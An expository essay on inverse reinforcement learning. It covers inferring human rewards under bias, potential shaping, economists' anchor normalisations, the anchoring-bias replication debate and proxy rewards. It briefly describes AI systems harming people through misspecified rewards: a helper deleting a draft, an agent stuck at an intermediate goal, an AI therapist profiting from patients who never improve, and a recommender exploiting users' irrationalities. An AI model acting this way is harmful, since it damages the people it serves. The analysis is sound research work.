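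*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. Most people recognise this as the planning fallacy, the common tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. An observer who assumes noisy rationality can't distinguish this from the opposite explanation, that the student overestimated the time required and wanted to finish even later. A more elaborate model can do worse. If the observer assumes that the student overvalues immediate rewards, it may infer that they enjoy long nights of writing, and a machine trying to help might then delete the draft so that they could enjoy writing it again.

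The student's case shows that a wrong assumption can mislead, but not how wrong it has to be. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for the standard models of behaviour and an observer with unlimited data. They found that the answer depends on what the observer wants to know.

If the observer only wants to know which actions are best, assuming noisy rationality gives the right answer about anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and the best one most often, even if the exact probabilities don't follow the formula. Random slips do no harm, but systematic errors like Nora's do, because they make a worse action the most frequent one. If the observer wants to rank all policies correctly, the assumption of noisy rationality tolerates a wrong value of β but no other error. The assumption that people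 are perfectly rational tolerates no error for either purpose, apart from trivial cases.

A nearly correct model can still give a very wrong reward. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank all policies alike and 1 means they are opposites. They prove that for any model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can correspond to a distance of almost 1. For example, an observer who sees Nora drink tea on 50.1 percent of evenings concludes that she prefers tea, but at 49.9 percent it would conclude that she prefers coffee. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof relies on cases like this, where the person hardly cares, and that such cases may be rare. A mistake about a faint preference also does the person little harm.

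Their result about the discount rate γ is harder to dismiss. If the observer assumes a rate even slightly different from the person's true one, no guarantee better than a distance of 0.5 is possible, and two rewards that far apart are almost unrelated. This is because potential shaping adds terms to the reward that don't affect behaviour, but these terms cancel only at the rate used to compute them. Suppose that Φ, the number assigned to each state, is 1,000 in one state. Terms that cancel at a rate of 0.90 leave a residue of 10 points at 0.91 every time the agent enters that state, which would outweigh a preference worth 1 point. The same guarantee fails if the observer is slightly wrong about how actions affect the environment.

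Any discount rate assumed for a person is bound to be somewhat wrong. As Shah and colleagues note, most people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but on the thirtieth day some of them take the $100 instead of waiting one more day for the $110. No constant discount rate produces both choices.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that a very mild error in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. Their theorems concern what an observer can guarantee, so they don't imply that a typical inference goes badly wrong. In experiments, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors, but that the errors shrink as the models improve.

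Skalse (2025) argues that no model of behaviour will ever be entirely correct, because a complete account of how preferences lead to actions would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. The argument appears in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an Oxford thesis with the same title as the paper.

Some uses of inverse reinforcement learning avoid the difficulty. If engineers only want a machine to copy an expert, any reward function that reproduces the expert's behaviour will do, whether or not the expert really has it. One of Armstrong and Mindermann's NeurIPS reviewers similarly objected that existing methods perform well enough without recovering the true reward. That is a fair defence of copying, but a machine that copied Nora would keep serving her tea in the evening whether or not she values it.

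### Learning the biases from data

Since nobody can list all human biases in advance, an engineer might let a neural network learn the planner as well as the reward. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019. They accepted that learning both was impossible without some assumptions, and looked for a small set that would be enough.

Shah and colleagues began by assuming that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This lets the observer combine evidence from many tasks, but someone who pursues a goal well in every task still looks exactly like someone who pursues its opposite badly in every task. The observer needs more than this assumption to tell them apart, so they tested two additions. In the first, the observer also assumes that the person is close to optimal, and the network starts as a rational planner and is adjusted to fit the person's behaviour. In the second, the observer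 knows the person's reward in some of the tasks, learns the planner from those, and uses it to infer the reward in the rest.

For Nora, the second kind of anchor might be a week of night shifts. Suppose the observer knows that she wants above all to stay awake at work, and sees her rely on coffee, which doesn't keep her awake, instead of a brisk walk, which would. The observer can then learn that she overestimates coffee's effect on her, and correct for the same mistake at home. This method works only if she makes the same mistake in both places. Shah and colleagues call the assumption of consistent planning a strong one, because people probably have different biases in different tasks. Somebody also has to tell the observer what Nora wants on her night shifts, and her behaviour can't confirm it.

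Shah and colleagues tested their methods on simulated agents that moved around a grid towards rewards of different sizes. Some of the agents were short-sighted, some were too confident or too cautious about slipping, and some gave in to a small reward on the way to a large one. Learning the planner led to better inferences than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network was a worse planner than an exact algorithm, and this reduced accuracy by much more than learning the bias improved it, so an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of rationality did better overall. Better networks may have narrowed that gap since 2019, but the method would still need an anchor.

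### Watching someone learn

A person who is still learning might reveal more about what they value than one with settled habits. Assuming that people improve with experience is also weaker than assuming that they already act well. One of Armstrong's readers had suggested something similar, using the example of a toddler who learns to choose a cupcake over a cricket. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) formalise this idea. A learner acts, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour. An observer sees the actions but not the rewards, and has to infer the reward function while watching.

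Their weakest assumption is that the learner is "no-regret", meaning that her average shortfall per step, or regret, falls towards zero over time. She may make any number of mistakes as long as this holds. The assumption does rule out reversal, because someone who pursued her goals backwards would never improve.

The observer can then find out what the learner likes best by predicting that the best action is whatever the learner did last time. With a single state and rewards between 0 and 1, if the learner's total shortfall after T steps is at most f(T), an observer that acts on these predictions has a total shortfall of at most f(T) + 1. With several states, the observer applies the rule in each state separately, and the bound becomes f(T) plus the number of states.

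In general, the observer can't learn anything else. Suppose Nora has coffee every morning. She is a perfect no-regret learner if coffee is worth 1 point and every other drink is worth nothing, but also if all drinks are worth the same, since then she can't choose badly. Any prediction the observer makes must be far from at least one of these reward functions, and watching for longer doesn't shrink the observer's average error.

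Knowing Nora's preferred action is enough for a helper that only has to keep making coffee, but not for one that runs out of coffee. It should make her tea if she likes all drinks equally, but go to the shop if she cares only for coffee. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make the general point that knowing the best action may be of little use in practice, and that one would want a reward function that still leads to good behaviour in a different environment.

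The no-regret assumption can also be false for real people. A no-regret learner has to try an option often enough to find out how good it is. If Nora wrongly believes that evening coffee would keep her awake, and so never drinks it, she won't discover her mistake. An observer that assumes she is a no-regret learner will then conclude that she likes tea best.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues return to noisy rationality to learn more than which action the learner likes best. They assume that she chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using her current estimates of the rewards, and that these estimates approach the truth as she learns. The observer then counts how often she takes each action and solves the formula for the rewards. If Nora ends up having coffee on 90 percent of mornings and tea on the other 10, and β is 1, coffee is worth about 2.2 points more than tea. If the learner's estimates improve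 at a typical rate, the observer's average error falls towards zero, at least for actions she has tried and situations she keeps encountering.

The additional information comes entirely from Nora's inferior choices. Under the Boltzmann formula, the rate at which she picks tea measures how much less she likes it, whereas a no-regret learner may stop picking it altogether. The observer therefore relies on the formula being an accurate description of how people make mistakes, and the authors doubt that it is. To choose the worse options at exactly the right rates, a perfect Boltzmann learner would need exact estimates of how good every option is, which a person with limited time and attention is unlikely to have. The authors leave more realistic learners to future work.

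## A choice of vegetables over ice cream: rewards for ends and for means

Nora's habits were hard to interpret because she might have been making mistakes. But even when a person makes no mistakes, her behaviour doesn't settle what her reward function is.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes Alice, whose AI assistant learns what she likes by watching her choose. Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy them more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. The assistant should cook vegetables more often in the first case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second.

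To put numbers on the two readings, suppose that vegetables lead to better health, ordinary ice cream doesn't, and Alice doesn't discount the future.

| Reading | Eating vegetables | Eating ice cream | Better health later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys vegetables | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Wants health | −1 | 1 | 3 |

Under both readings, vegetables come to 2 points in total and ice cream to 1. Alice therefore chooses vegetables under either reading, and if she chose with some randomness, she would choose them equally often under both. Suppose a shop then starts to sell ice cream that is as healthy as vegetables. If Alice enjoys vegetables, she keeps eating them, because the new ice cream is still worth only 1. If she wants health, the new ice cream is worth 4 and she switches.

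In the second reading, health is what Marklund and colleagues call a *terminal* goal, something Alice wants for itself, and eating vegetables is an *instrumental* goal, a means to health. In that reading, the vegetables have a low reward but lead to a state of high value. The first reading moves the 3 points that belong to health to the earlier step of eating the vegetables. Potential shaping moves points in this way, and it explains both why Alice's choices can't reveal the difference between the readings and why the difference matters later.

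### Paying early

A program whose only reward comes at the end of a long task learns slowly, so engineers like to add rewards for progress. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed that potential shaping does so without changing which behaviour is best. In the version that Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) use in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, the shaped reward for going from state s to state s′ by action a is

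R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ(s), the potential of state s, is 0 if s ends the task. Along a path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it, and so on. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. The first term is zero if the task has ended, and shrinks towards zero if the path goes on for ever. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which is the same whatever the agent does.

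An agent starts in room 1 of three rooms in a row and receives 1 point for entering room 3, where the episode ends. The discount rate is 0.9. We put a potential of 5 on room 2 and 0 on the others.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| From room 1 to room 2 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| Waiting in room 2 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 |
| From room 2 to room 3 | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4 |
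| Total from room 1 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9 |

Under the shaped reward, an agent that waits in room 2 for ever loses 5 points in all and one that leaves loses 4, so leaving is better by 1 point, just as it is under the original reward. Someone who saw only the shaped numbers might still think that the agent loves reaching room 2 and hates leaving it.

The potential should be zero when the task ends. If room 3 had a positive potential, an agent that finished there would keep a bonus that no later step takes back. With two exits, a large enough potential on the worse one would make it the more rewarding choice.

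*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) sets out the theorem that, for an agent that chooses by the noisy-rational formula in a fixed environment with a fixed discount rate, two reward functions that depend on state and action produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ by potential shaping. However long an observer watches, it therefore cannot determine one number for each state, the potential. The theorem goes back to the economists Magnac and Thesmar and, in the language of reinforcement learning, to Cao and colleagues.

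Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an observer can set the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. This reward fits the behaviour perfectly and belongs to the same family, because it is the original reward shaped with each state's value as the potential. It resembles the explanation that Nora wants whatever she does, except that assuming the agent is rational does not rule it out.

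### A jammed door

Suppose room 1 now has two ways into room 2, a door and a detour that takes just as long, and a programmer stores the shaped rewards in a table by state and action. Pushing the door in room 1 and taking the detour each earn 4.5. The total is 0.9 either way, so nothing appears wrong.

Then the door jams, so pushing it leaves the agent where it was. The table still gives a reward of 4.5 for every push, so pushing for ever is worth 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45, while the detour is worth 0.9. A learner that optimises the table therefore pushes the jammed door for ever. With the original reward, pushing the door has no reward, so the learner takes the detour.

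Even if the door sticks on only one push in ten, the shaped learner prefers it to the detour, by about 1.4 points to 0.9, because each failed push earns another 4.5 points. Under the original reward, the detour is very slightly better.

The 4.5 points were an early reward for arriving in room 2, but the table records them as a reward for pushing. In such a table, the added term is γ times the *expected* potential of the next state, minus the potential of the current one, and the programmer calculated that expectation while the door still opened. Rawat and Rust describe the general problem that reward functions that fit the same behaviour can predict different behaviour once actions have different effects. The healthier ice cream created this problem in Alice's case by changing the effects of eating ice cream.

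A table with a separate entry for each outcome avoids the trap, because a push that leaves the agent in room 1 then earns 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0. A programmer who knows the potential can compute that entry, but an observer has to infer it from behaviour. While the door worked, no push left the agent in room 1, so any number in that entry, even 100, fits the observations. Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general when rewards may depend on the next state. If an action's effects change, the old behaviour doesn't limit the reward that an observer might expect from that action. If every action's effects change, any policy could seem optimal.

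Fu and colleagues showed the practical difference in a 2018 experiment that Rawat and Rust describe. They had learners infer rewards from demonstrations of a simulated four-legged ant walking, then disabled two of its legs. The ant failed completely with a standard method, which mixes the effects of the old body into the reward. It developed a new crawling gait with a method that learns a reward for each state and a separate shaping term, then keeps only the reward.

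The second method works by assuming that the reward depends only on the state, so an agent's actions matter only through the states they lead to. Kang lists three more conditions needed to guarantee that the method recovers the right reward: actions must have deterministic effects, the states must be sufficiently connected and well covered by the data, and training must reach its exact optimum. If any of the four conditions fails, the ambiguity can return. In the first reading of Alice's choice, the pleasure comes from the eating itself, so this kind of method would have to treat "is eating vegetables" as a state.

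Inferred rewards can still be very useful where actions keep their usual effects, as in route planning, where a left turn leads to the same street before and after the inference. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million trips to infer what Google Maps users want from a route, and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

### Which data would tell the rewards apart

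Skalse and colleagues worked out what unlimited data of several kinds would leave undetermined about an agent's reward function. The table shows their results applied to the three rooms with a working door, assuming that the agent always starts in room 1. It omits rewards for events that the data can't contain.

| Unlimited data | What stays open | Excludes the shaped rewards? |
|---|---|---|
| Choices of a perfectly optimal agent | Every reward function with the same best actions | No |
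| Choices of a noisily rational agent | Potential shaping, and how a reward divides among an action's possible outcomes | No |
| Noisy comparisons of whole paths from the start | Potential shaping with equal potential on all starting states | No |
| Noisy comparisons of path fragments of any length | Nothing more | Yes |

A perfectly optimal agent's behaviour reveals the least about its rewards, since it walks from room 1 to room 3 whether the prize is 1 point or 100. A noisily rational agent reveals the size of the prize, because it makes fewer mistakes when the prize is larger, but it behaves identically under the original and the shaped rewards. People who compare whole paths also behave identically under both, because each path from room 1 has the same total reward under one as under the other.

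Comparisons of fragments of behaviour can distinguish the original reward from the shaped one. Walking from room 1 to room 2 and stopping is worth 0 under the original reward, no better than standing still, but 4.5 under the shaped one. This works only if people judge a fragment by the reward inside it, but they also tend to judge it by where it leads. Skalse and colleagues warn that a kind of data may look less ambiguous because the model of how people produce it is less realistic.

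Another approach is to watch the same agent in a different environment. If the observer of the three rooms had seen the agent in front of the jammed door, they could have ruled out the stored table, because it predicts that the agent will push the door, but the agent takes the detour. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments are enough to identify the reward up to a constant, as long as the effects of actions differ sufficiently between them, so merely repainting the door would not help.

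The jammed door does well by this standard. If the observer sees a noisily rational agent in the rooms both with the door working and with it jammed, the observer can exclude every potential except those that have the same value in rooms 1 and 2. Those remaining potentials don't change the best behaviour in either environment.

Cao and colleagues' result requires only two environments, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann asked for all of them. It still requires the agent to have the same reward in both environments and to understand what has changed. Alice, for example, would have to know that the new ice cream is healthy. If she doesn't, her refusal of it looks like a love of vegetables.

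Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two kinds of data narrows the possibilities whenever each kind resolves an ambiguity that the other doesn't. But they find that the popular kinds mostly leave the same ambiguities unresolved within a single environment, so they recommend gathering data from several environments.

An assistant could also ask Alice. It might learn more from asking whether she would choose ice cream if it were healthy than from watching a year of her lunches. In *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) recommends that systems keep learning about the reward while they act, so that they can check with a person before a wrong guess does much damage.

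### The economists' anchor

Economists have studied the same problem since the 1980s under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. They model people who look ahead and choose among a few options at each step, and they attribute the apparent randomness of the choices to influences the economist can't see. Kang proves that the standard form of this model is mathematically the same as the model of a noisily rational agent.

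Economists often need to predict behaviour under conditions that nobody has tried. Denmark, for instance, has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied too little for anyone to observe the effect of a cut. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then calculated what would happen under other taxes, which requires a definite reward function. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol would benefit most citizens, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

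To get one, economists usually choose an *anchor action* in each state and declare its reward known, often zero. In John Rust's classic study of bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, and the cost of a new engine is part of the model. This supplies the one missing number per state, and the rest follows in three steps:

1. The economist compares how often people take two actions in a state. With β at 1, the logarithm of the ratio equals the difference in total expected reward between the two actions.
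2. The anchor's reward is known. From how often people take the anchor, and from where it leads, the economist calculates the value of every state.
3. From the total for each action the economist subtracts the discounted value of the state it leads to. What is left is the action's own reward.

Waiting is a natural anchor in the three rooms. Suppose an economist sets the reward for waiting to 0 in rooms 1 and 2. The shaped rewards give −0.5 for waiting in room 2, so the anchor excludes them, and the economist recovers the original reward.

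But suppose room 2 is cold, and waiting there really gives the agent −0.5 points per step. The economist still sets the reward for waiting there to 0. The three steps, applied to the same behaviour, now give −4.5 for leaving room 1 by either route and 6 for going on to room 3. These numbers fit the behaviour perfectly, and the total from room 1 is still −4.5 + 0.9 × 6 = 0.9.

If both routes out of room 1 start to fail half the time, the economist calculates that trying to leave is worth about −3.3 and waiting in room 1 is worth 0, and so predicts that the agent will give up. For the real agent, trying is worth about 0.8, so it keeps trying. The economist's half-point mistake about a cold room led to a wrong prediction about what the agent does in room 1.

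Descriptions of the anchor seem to conflict. Kang calls it "a *normalization*, not a restriction", because it doesn't limit the behaviour that the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards and possibly wrong predictions. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (Gao, 2026) offers a criterion that reconciles the two. A prediction is independent of the normalisation only if all the equivalent versions of the model give the same prediction. In the rooms example, they predict the same behaviour while the routes work, but different behaviour when the routes begin to fail. The anchor is harmless if it only labels one of these versions, but anyone who uses it to predict behaviour in changed surroundings is assuming something about what the person wants.

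The criterion also shows which predictions are safe. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) summarises Aguirregabiria and Suzuki's finding that the normalisation does not bias predictions if the new policy adds a known amount to a payoff, but seriously biases them if the policy changes the effects of actions or the discount rate. In the cold-room case, a bonus of 2 points a step for waiting in room 2 makes the agent stay there under both the real and the inferred rewards, by the same margin of 14 points. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues later extended the analysis to nearly every kind of prediction that economists make about a single decision-maker. They also found that predictions may be unsafe even for a known addition when several decision-makers respond to each other, as competing firms do.

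Percentages are especially misleading. Gao compares them to percentage changes in temperature. A rise from 1°C to 11°C is an increase of 1,000 percent in Celsius but only 3.6 percent in Kelvin, because the two scales put zero in different places. A policy that doubles the reward for entering room 3 adds 1 point to the agent's real reward and 6 to the inferred one.

The anchor also assumes that the discount rate is known. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) recounts that Magnac and Thesmar showed that choices alone can't separate the discount rate from the payoffs unless one restricts what people may want. Alice may value better health at 3 points and not discount it, or value it at 6 points and discount it by half because it comes later. She chooses the same lunch either way, but in the second case she would value a treatment that worked immediately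 twice as much. Rawat and Rust mention a solution by Yao and colleagues, who show that observing experts who plan over different lengths of time can identify both the rewards and the discount rate.

Finally, the method requires knowing what people believe about the effects of their actions. If Alice cares about health, she chooses vegetables because she thinks they are healthy, whether or not they are. Economists commonly assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities.

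When an agent's goal seems obvious, economists can assume the reward and infer the agent's beliefs from its behaviour. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues (2025), who set the reward at 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. The researchers use where players aim their serves at each score to infer how the players think each direction affects their chances. They can do this only because they also restrict the form the beliefs can take. The assumption about the reward seems safe for a professional match. In a friendly game, however, a player who keeps trying a spectacular serve that usually fails may overestimate its chances or may just enjoy hitting it. An economist who assumed that only winning mattered would attribute the choice entirely to the player's beliefs.

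### A small reward for a means

So far, the wrong rewards have done harm only after the environment changed. Marklund and colleagues construct an example in which the environment stays the same and a small error leads to the worst possible outcome.

The three states are the *common state*, with a reward of 0, the *means*, with a reward of −1, and the *end*, with a large reward, say 20. In the common state and at the means, the agent can stay or try to move on. Attempts to leave the common state rarely succeed, say once in 100 tries, and a successful attempt takes the agent to the means. From the means, one move takes it to the end, and from the end it always returns to the common state. The agent maximises its average reward per step.

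Each cycle takes 102 steps on average (100 in the common state, one at the means and one at the end) and earns the agent 20 − 1 = 19 points. Now suppose the designer, or a program that infers the reward, gives the means a small positive reward of 1, a twentieth of the end's reward, and gets everything else right.

| Policy | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going round | 19/102 ≈ 0.19 | 21/102 ≈ 0.21 |
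| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the means and stay there | −1 | 1 |

An agent that optimises the proxy goes to the means and never leaves. It then receives −1 at every step, and no policy can do worse. The proxy reward for the means doesn't have to be 1, since anything above about 0.2 has the same effect.

The size of the error matters less than how long it takes to get back to the end. If leaving the common state took 15 tries on average, a round would take 17 steps and earn 21/17 ≈ 1.24 in proxy reward per step. That is more than the agent would earn by staying at the means, so the same error would do no harm. With these rewards, the agent stays at the means only if leaving the common state takes more than 19 tries on average.

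This sort of error arises when someone confuses a state's reward with its value. The means has a low reward but a high value, because it leads to the end. Marklund and colleagues consider proxies that mix the two. With the figures used here, a mixture of 93 percent true reward and 7 percent value is enough to trap the agent. They prove that any fixed share of value, however small, leaves the agent with −1 per step if the end is worth enough and the way back to it is slow enough. The usual way of learning rewards from people's comparisons tends to produce such mixtures.

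A reward for progress can encourage the agent to go where a person would want it to go. Potential shaping does this safely because it later takes the bonus back. For example, a designer could give 2 points for arriving at the means and deduct 2 for leaving. Staying there would still earn −1 per step, and a full round would still earn 19. The faulty proxy instead repeatedly rewards the agent for being at the means and deducts nothing.

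Marklund and colleagues proved their theorem only for this example and acknowledge that real learned rewards are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value. They expect similar failures wherever an agent can rarely reach the end but can return at will to a promising state that yields little in itself. Several trained agents have behaved this way. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for getting closer to a goal, and it learned to circle the goal without arriving. Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained an agent with a learned reward on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must climb a ladder to reach a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

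Their hypothetical case of an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder is more serious. Human therapists often ask a patient to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for perhaps a minute at first and then for gradually longer periods. A reward function learned from the therapists' transcripts might give points for each short success. The AI would then earn more points from a patient who kept coming but never progressed beyond resisting for one minute than from one who was cured and stopped coming. The provider would presumably notice and correct this, but the AI might then settle on another intermediate step that also needed correcting.

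## A price anchored on a random number: bias or preference

People disagree about many supposed mistakes, but some seem beyond dispute. A common example is the *anchoring bias*. After considering a number, even an irrelevant one, people name a price close to it. (This anchor is unrelated to the anchor action that economists use to fix a reward.) If we could explain why this is a mistake, we could give that explanation to a machine as a normative assumption.

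### Bids that followed a social security number

The standard demonstration is an experiment in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003). Fifty-five business students were shown six products with an average retail price of about $70. For each product, they first said whether they would buy it for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their US social security number, then stated the most they would pay. Chance determined whether a student's yes-or-no answer or stated maximum would count. If the maximum counted, the student bought the product only if a randomly drawn price was no higher than that maximum, and paid the drawn price, so it was best to answer honestly.

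The students' average bids rose with their digits:

| Last two digits | Cordless keyboard | Rare wine | Belgian chocolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $16.09 | $11.73 | $9.55 |
| Second fifth | $26.82 | $22.45 | $10.64 |
| Third fifth | $29.27 | $18.09 | $12.45 |
| Fourth fifth | $34.55 | $24.55 | $13.27 |
| Highest fifth | $55.64 | $37.55 | $20.64 |

Across the six products, the correlation between digits and bids ranged from 0.32 to 0.52. Yet more than 95 percent of the students bid more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the rare wine than for an average one. Ariely and colleagues conclude that the students knew how the products ranked but not how much each was worth to them. They argue that a first, arbitrary price becomes a precedent, and people keep their later prices consistent with it. An observer who inferred a reward function from one student's bids might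 find the bids orderly, although different digits would have produced a different reward function.

Another experiment by the same researchers makes it less likely that the students took the number as a hint about quality. In it, 132 participants listened to a shrill 30-second sound. One group then said whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, a second group said whether they would for 50 cents, and a third group was asked neither question. All participants then named the lowest payments they would accept for hearing it for various lengths of time. The average was about 40 cents after the 10-cent question, 60 cents after the 50-cent question and 44 cents with no question. The participants had just heard the sound, so they needed no hint about how unpleasant it was.

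### Whether the effect is real

Later researchers have had mixed results. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the product experiment in a laboratory, using computer-generated random numbers. When 79 students named selling prices, the correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.21, and only one was statistically significant. When 78 students named buying prices, all the correlations were close to zero. Fudenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the move from a classroom to a laboratory may explain the difference, but if it does, the original effect is fragile.

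Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, made it obvious to subjects that the price was random. Each of the 316 subjects rolled a ten-sided die twice to get a price between €0 and €9.90, and said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for it. The fifth of subjects with the highest prices then asked only 7 percent more for the wine than the fifth with the lowest, a difference that chance could easily produce. In the original experiment, the highest fifth had bid two to three times as much as the lowest.

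A failed replication can also be too imprecise to count against the original. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the experiment with the unpleasant sound and reported that it failed to replicate. Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, pointed out that the replication's data were compatible with no effect, but also with one much larger than the original. Simonsohn repeats the social security experiment with his students every year and reports that it replicates.

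Small studies can mislead in the other direction, because only an exaggerated effect is large enough to reach statistical significance. Li, Weigel and colleagues (2025), in *Underpowered studies and exaggerated effects*, estimate that studies of anchoring, including replications, routinely have less than a 30 percent chance of detecting the effect they look for. They repeated a study that had reported a 31 percent rise in bids. Their design had a 96 percent chance of detecting a rise that large, and they rejected an effect of that size.

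The evidence for anchoring in general is stronger. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, an analysis of 2,601 published results, puts the average effect at 0.83 standard deviations, which is large. But it finds evidence of weaker effects, or none, when the number is random or when people have money at stake, and the social security experiment had both features. The 2003 figures are therefore probably too high for purchases in general, and the effect may vanish when people can see that the number is random. What would make the effect a bias is a separate question, since people who hear the experiment described call it one before they know whether it replicates.

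### Nuts and numbers

Armstrong compares anchoring with an ordinary taste. A viewer watches a film scene and then says how much they would pay for a bar of chocolate. In one version, a character wonders what to pay for the bar and spins a wheel, which stops at £0.01 or £100. In the other, a character bites into the bar and reveals whether it contains nuts. The viewer offers £1 after the low number and £3 after the high one. They also offer £1 for a bar without nuts and £3 for a bar with them.

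In both versions, one detail of the film changes the price by £2. The viewer may like nuts and be easily swayed by numbers, or may like paying a price close to a recent number and be easily swayed by nuts. Both accounts predict the same offers, so we can't tell from the offers which is right.

*Three anchorings*, another of Armstrong's posts, adds a case in between, where the chocolates are the same but one vendor is polite and the other very rude. Armstrong predicts that people will pay less to the rude vendor but disagree about whether this is a bias. He expects almost everyone to say that the random number causes a bias and that a delicious taste doesn't. He didn't run these experiments or survey anyone, but his predictions are plausible.

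Someone who prefers cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch isn't contradicting themselves, because the time of day matters to what they want. Logic doesn't distinguish this from the case of someone whose price for an item changes with a random number they have just seen. As Armstrong puts it in *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives*, rationality is mainly a theory about what doesn't matter. People call anchoring a bias because they have already decided that the random number doesn't matter.

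Economists often try to show irrationality with a *money pump*, a series of trades that each look attractive to the victim but together leave them poorer. A reader of the post replied that a money pump proves nothing if the victim enjoys the trades, because they are then paying for entertainment. Similarly, someone who loved being anchored could sensibly pay extra for it. The reader concluded that we can't call these patterns biases without an account of what sort of thing people care about.

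A machine that gets this wrong can do harm. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a recommender that offers a user one of 1,000 videos each day. Five features of a video, such as its genre, relate to the user's preferences, and five, such as cliffhangers, exploit irrationalities. The user watches the whole video with probability

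exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

where Δ_R measures how far the video is from the user's preferences and Δ_p how far its tricks are from those that work on this user. The two distances have the same effect, so viewing records alone can't reveal which features are the tricks. But in the simulation only a small Δ_R benefits the user.

A recommender that had full information about the user and chose videos to maximise completed views got a completed view about 77 percent of the time, but left the user about 2.4 points worse off than if they had done something else. One that chose the video the user would like best got a completed view only 46 percent of the time, but left the user about 3 points better off. If a programmer had swapped the labels on the two sets of features, the second recommender would have chosen the most effective cliffhangers and counted them as benefiting the user.

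### Looking inside the buyer

Armstrong proposes looking at how the buyer arrives at the price. He imagines a buyer with two parts, a *modeller* and an *assessor*. The modeller works out which facts matter and sends the assessor a question about them. The assessor returns a price, which the buyer announces. Both parts also see the film.

| Buyer | Question after the wheel | Question after the bite | Verdict on the number | Verdict on the nuts |
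|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | What is a bar worth? | What is a bar with (or without) nuts worth? | Bias | Preference |
| Non-human | What is a bar worth, given that the film price was high (or low)? | What is a bar worth? | Preference | Bias |

In the human-like buyer, the modeller leaves the number on the wheel out of the question it passes to the assessor, but the number still influences the assessor, which also receives the film as input. Under Armstrong's normative assumption, a detail counts as a preference if the modeller passes it on, and as a bias if it changes the price without being part of the question. The non-human buyer makes exactly the same offers, but under this assumption its preference and bias are swapped. Armstrong thinks a creature built this way really would value the random number and be biased by nuts, though he wouldn't call it human.

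On this account, people who call anchoring a bias may mean that the number isn't one of the buyer's reasons. The account is hard to apply to a real brain because Armstrong assumes that the parts and their messages match their labels. The variables in Alice's poker program raise the same problem.

The assumption can also misclassify ordinary pleasures. Suppose quiet music makes someone enjoy a restaurant more, though they never notice it. Their modeller wouldn't mention the music, so its effect would count as a bias, and a helper might turn the music off. But someone who has absorbed the idea that expensive wine is better would include the price in the question, so its effect would count as a preference even if they couldn't taste the difference.

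### Sincere regret

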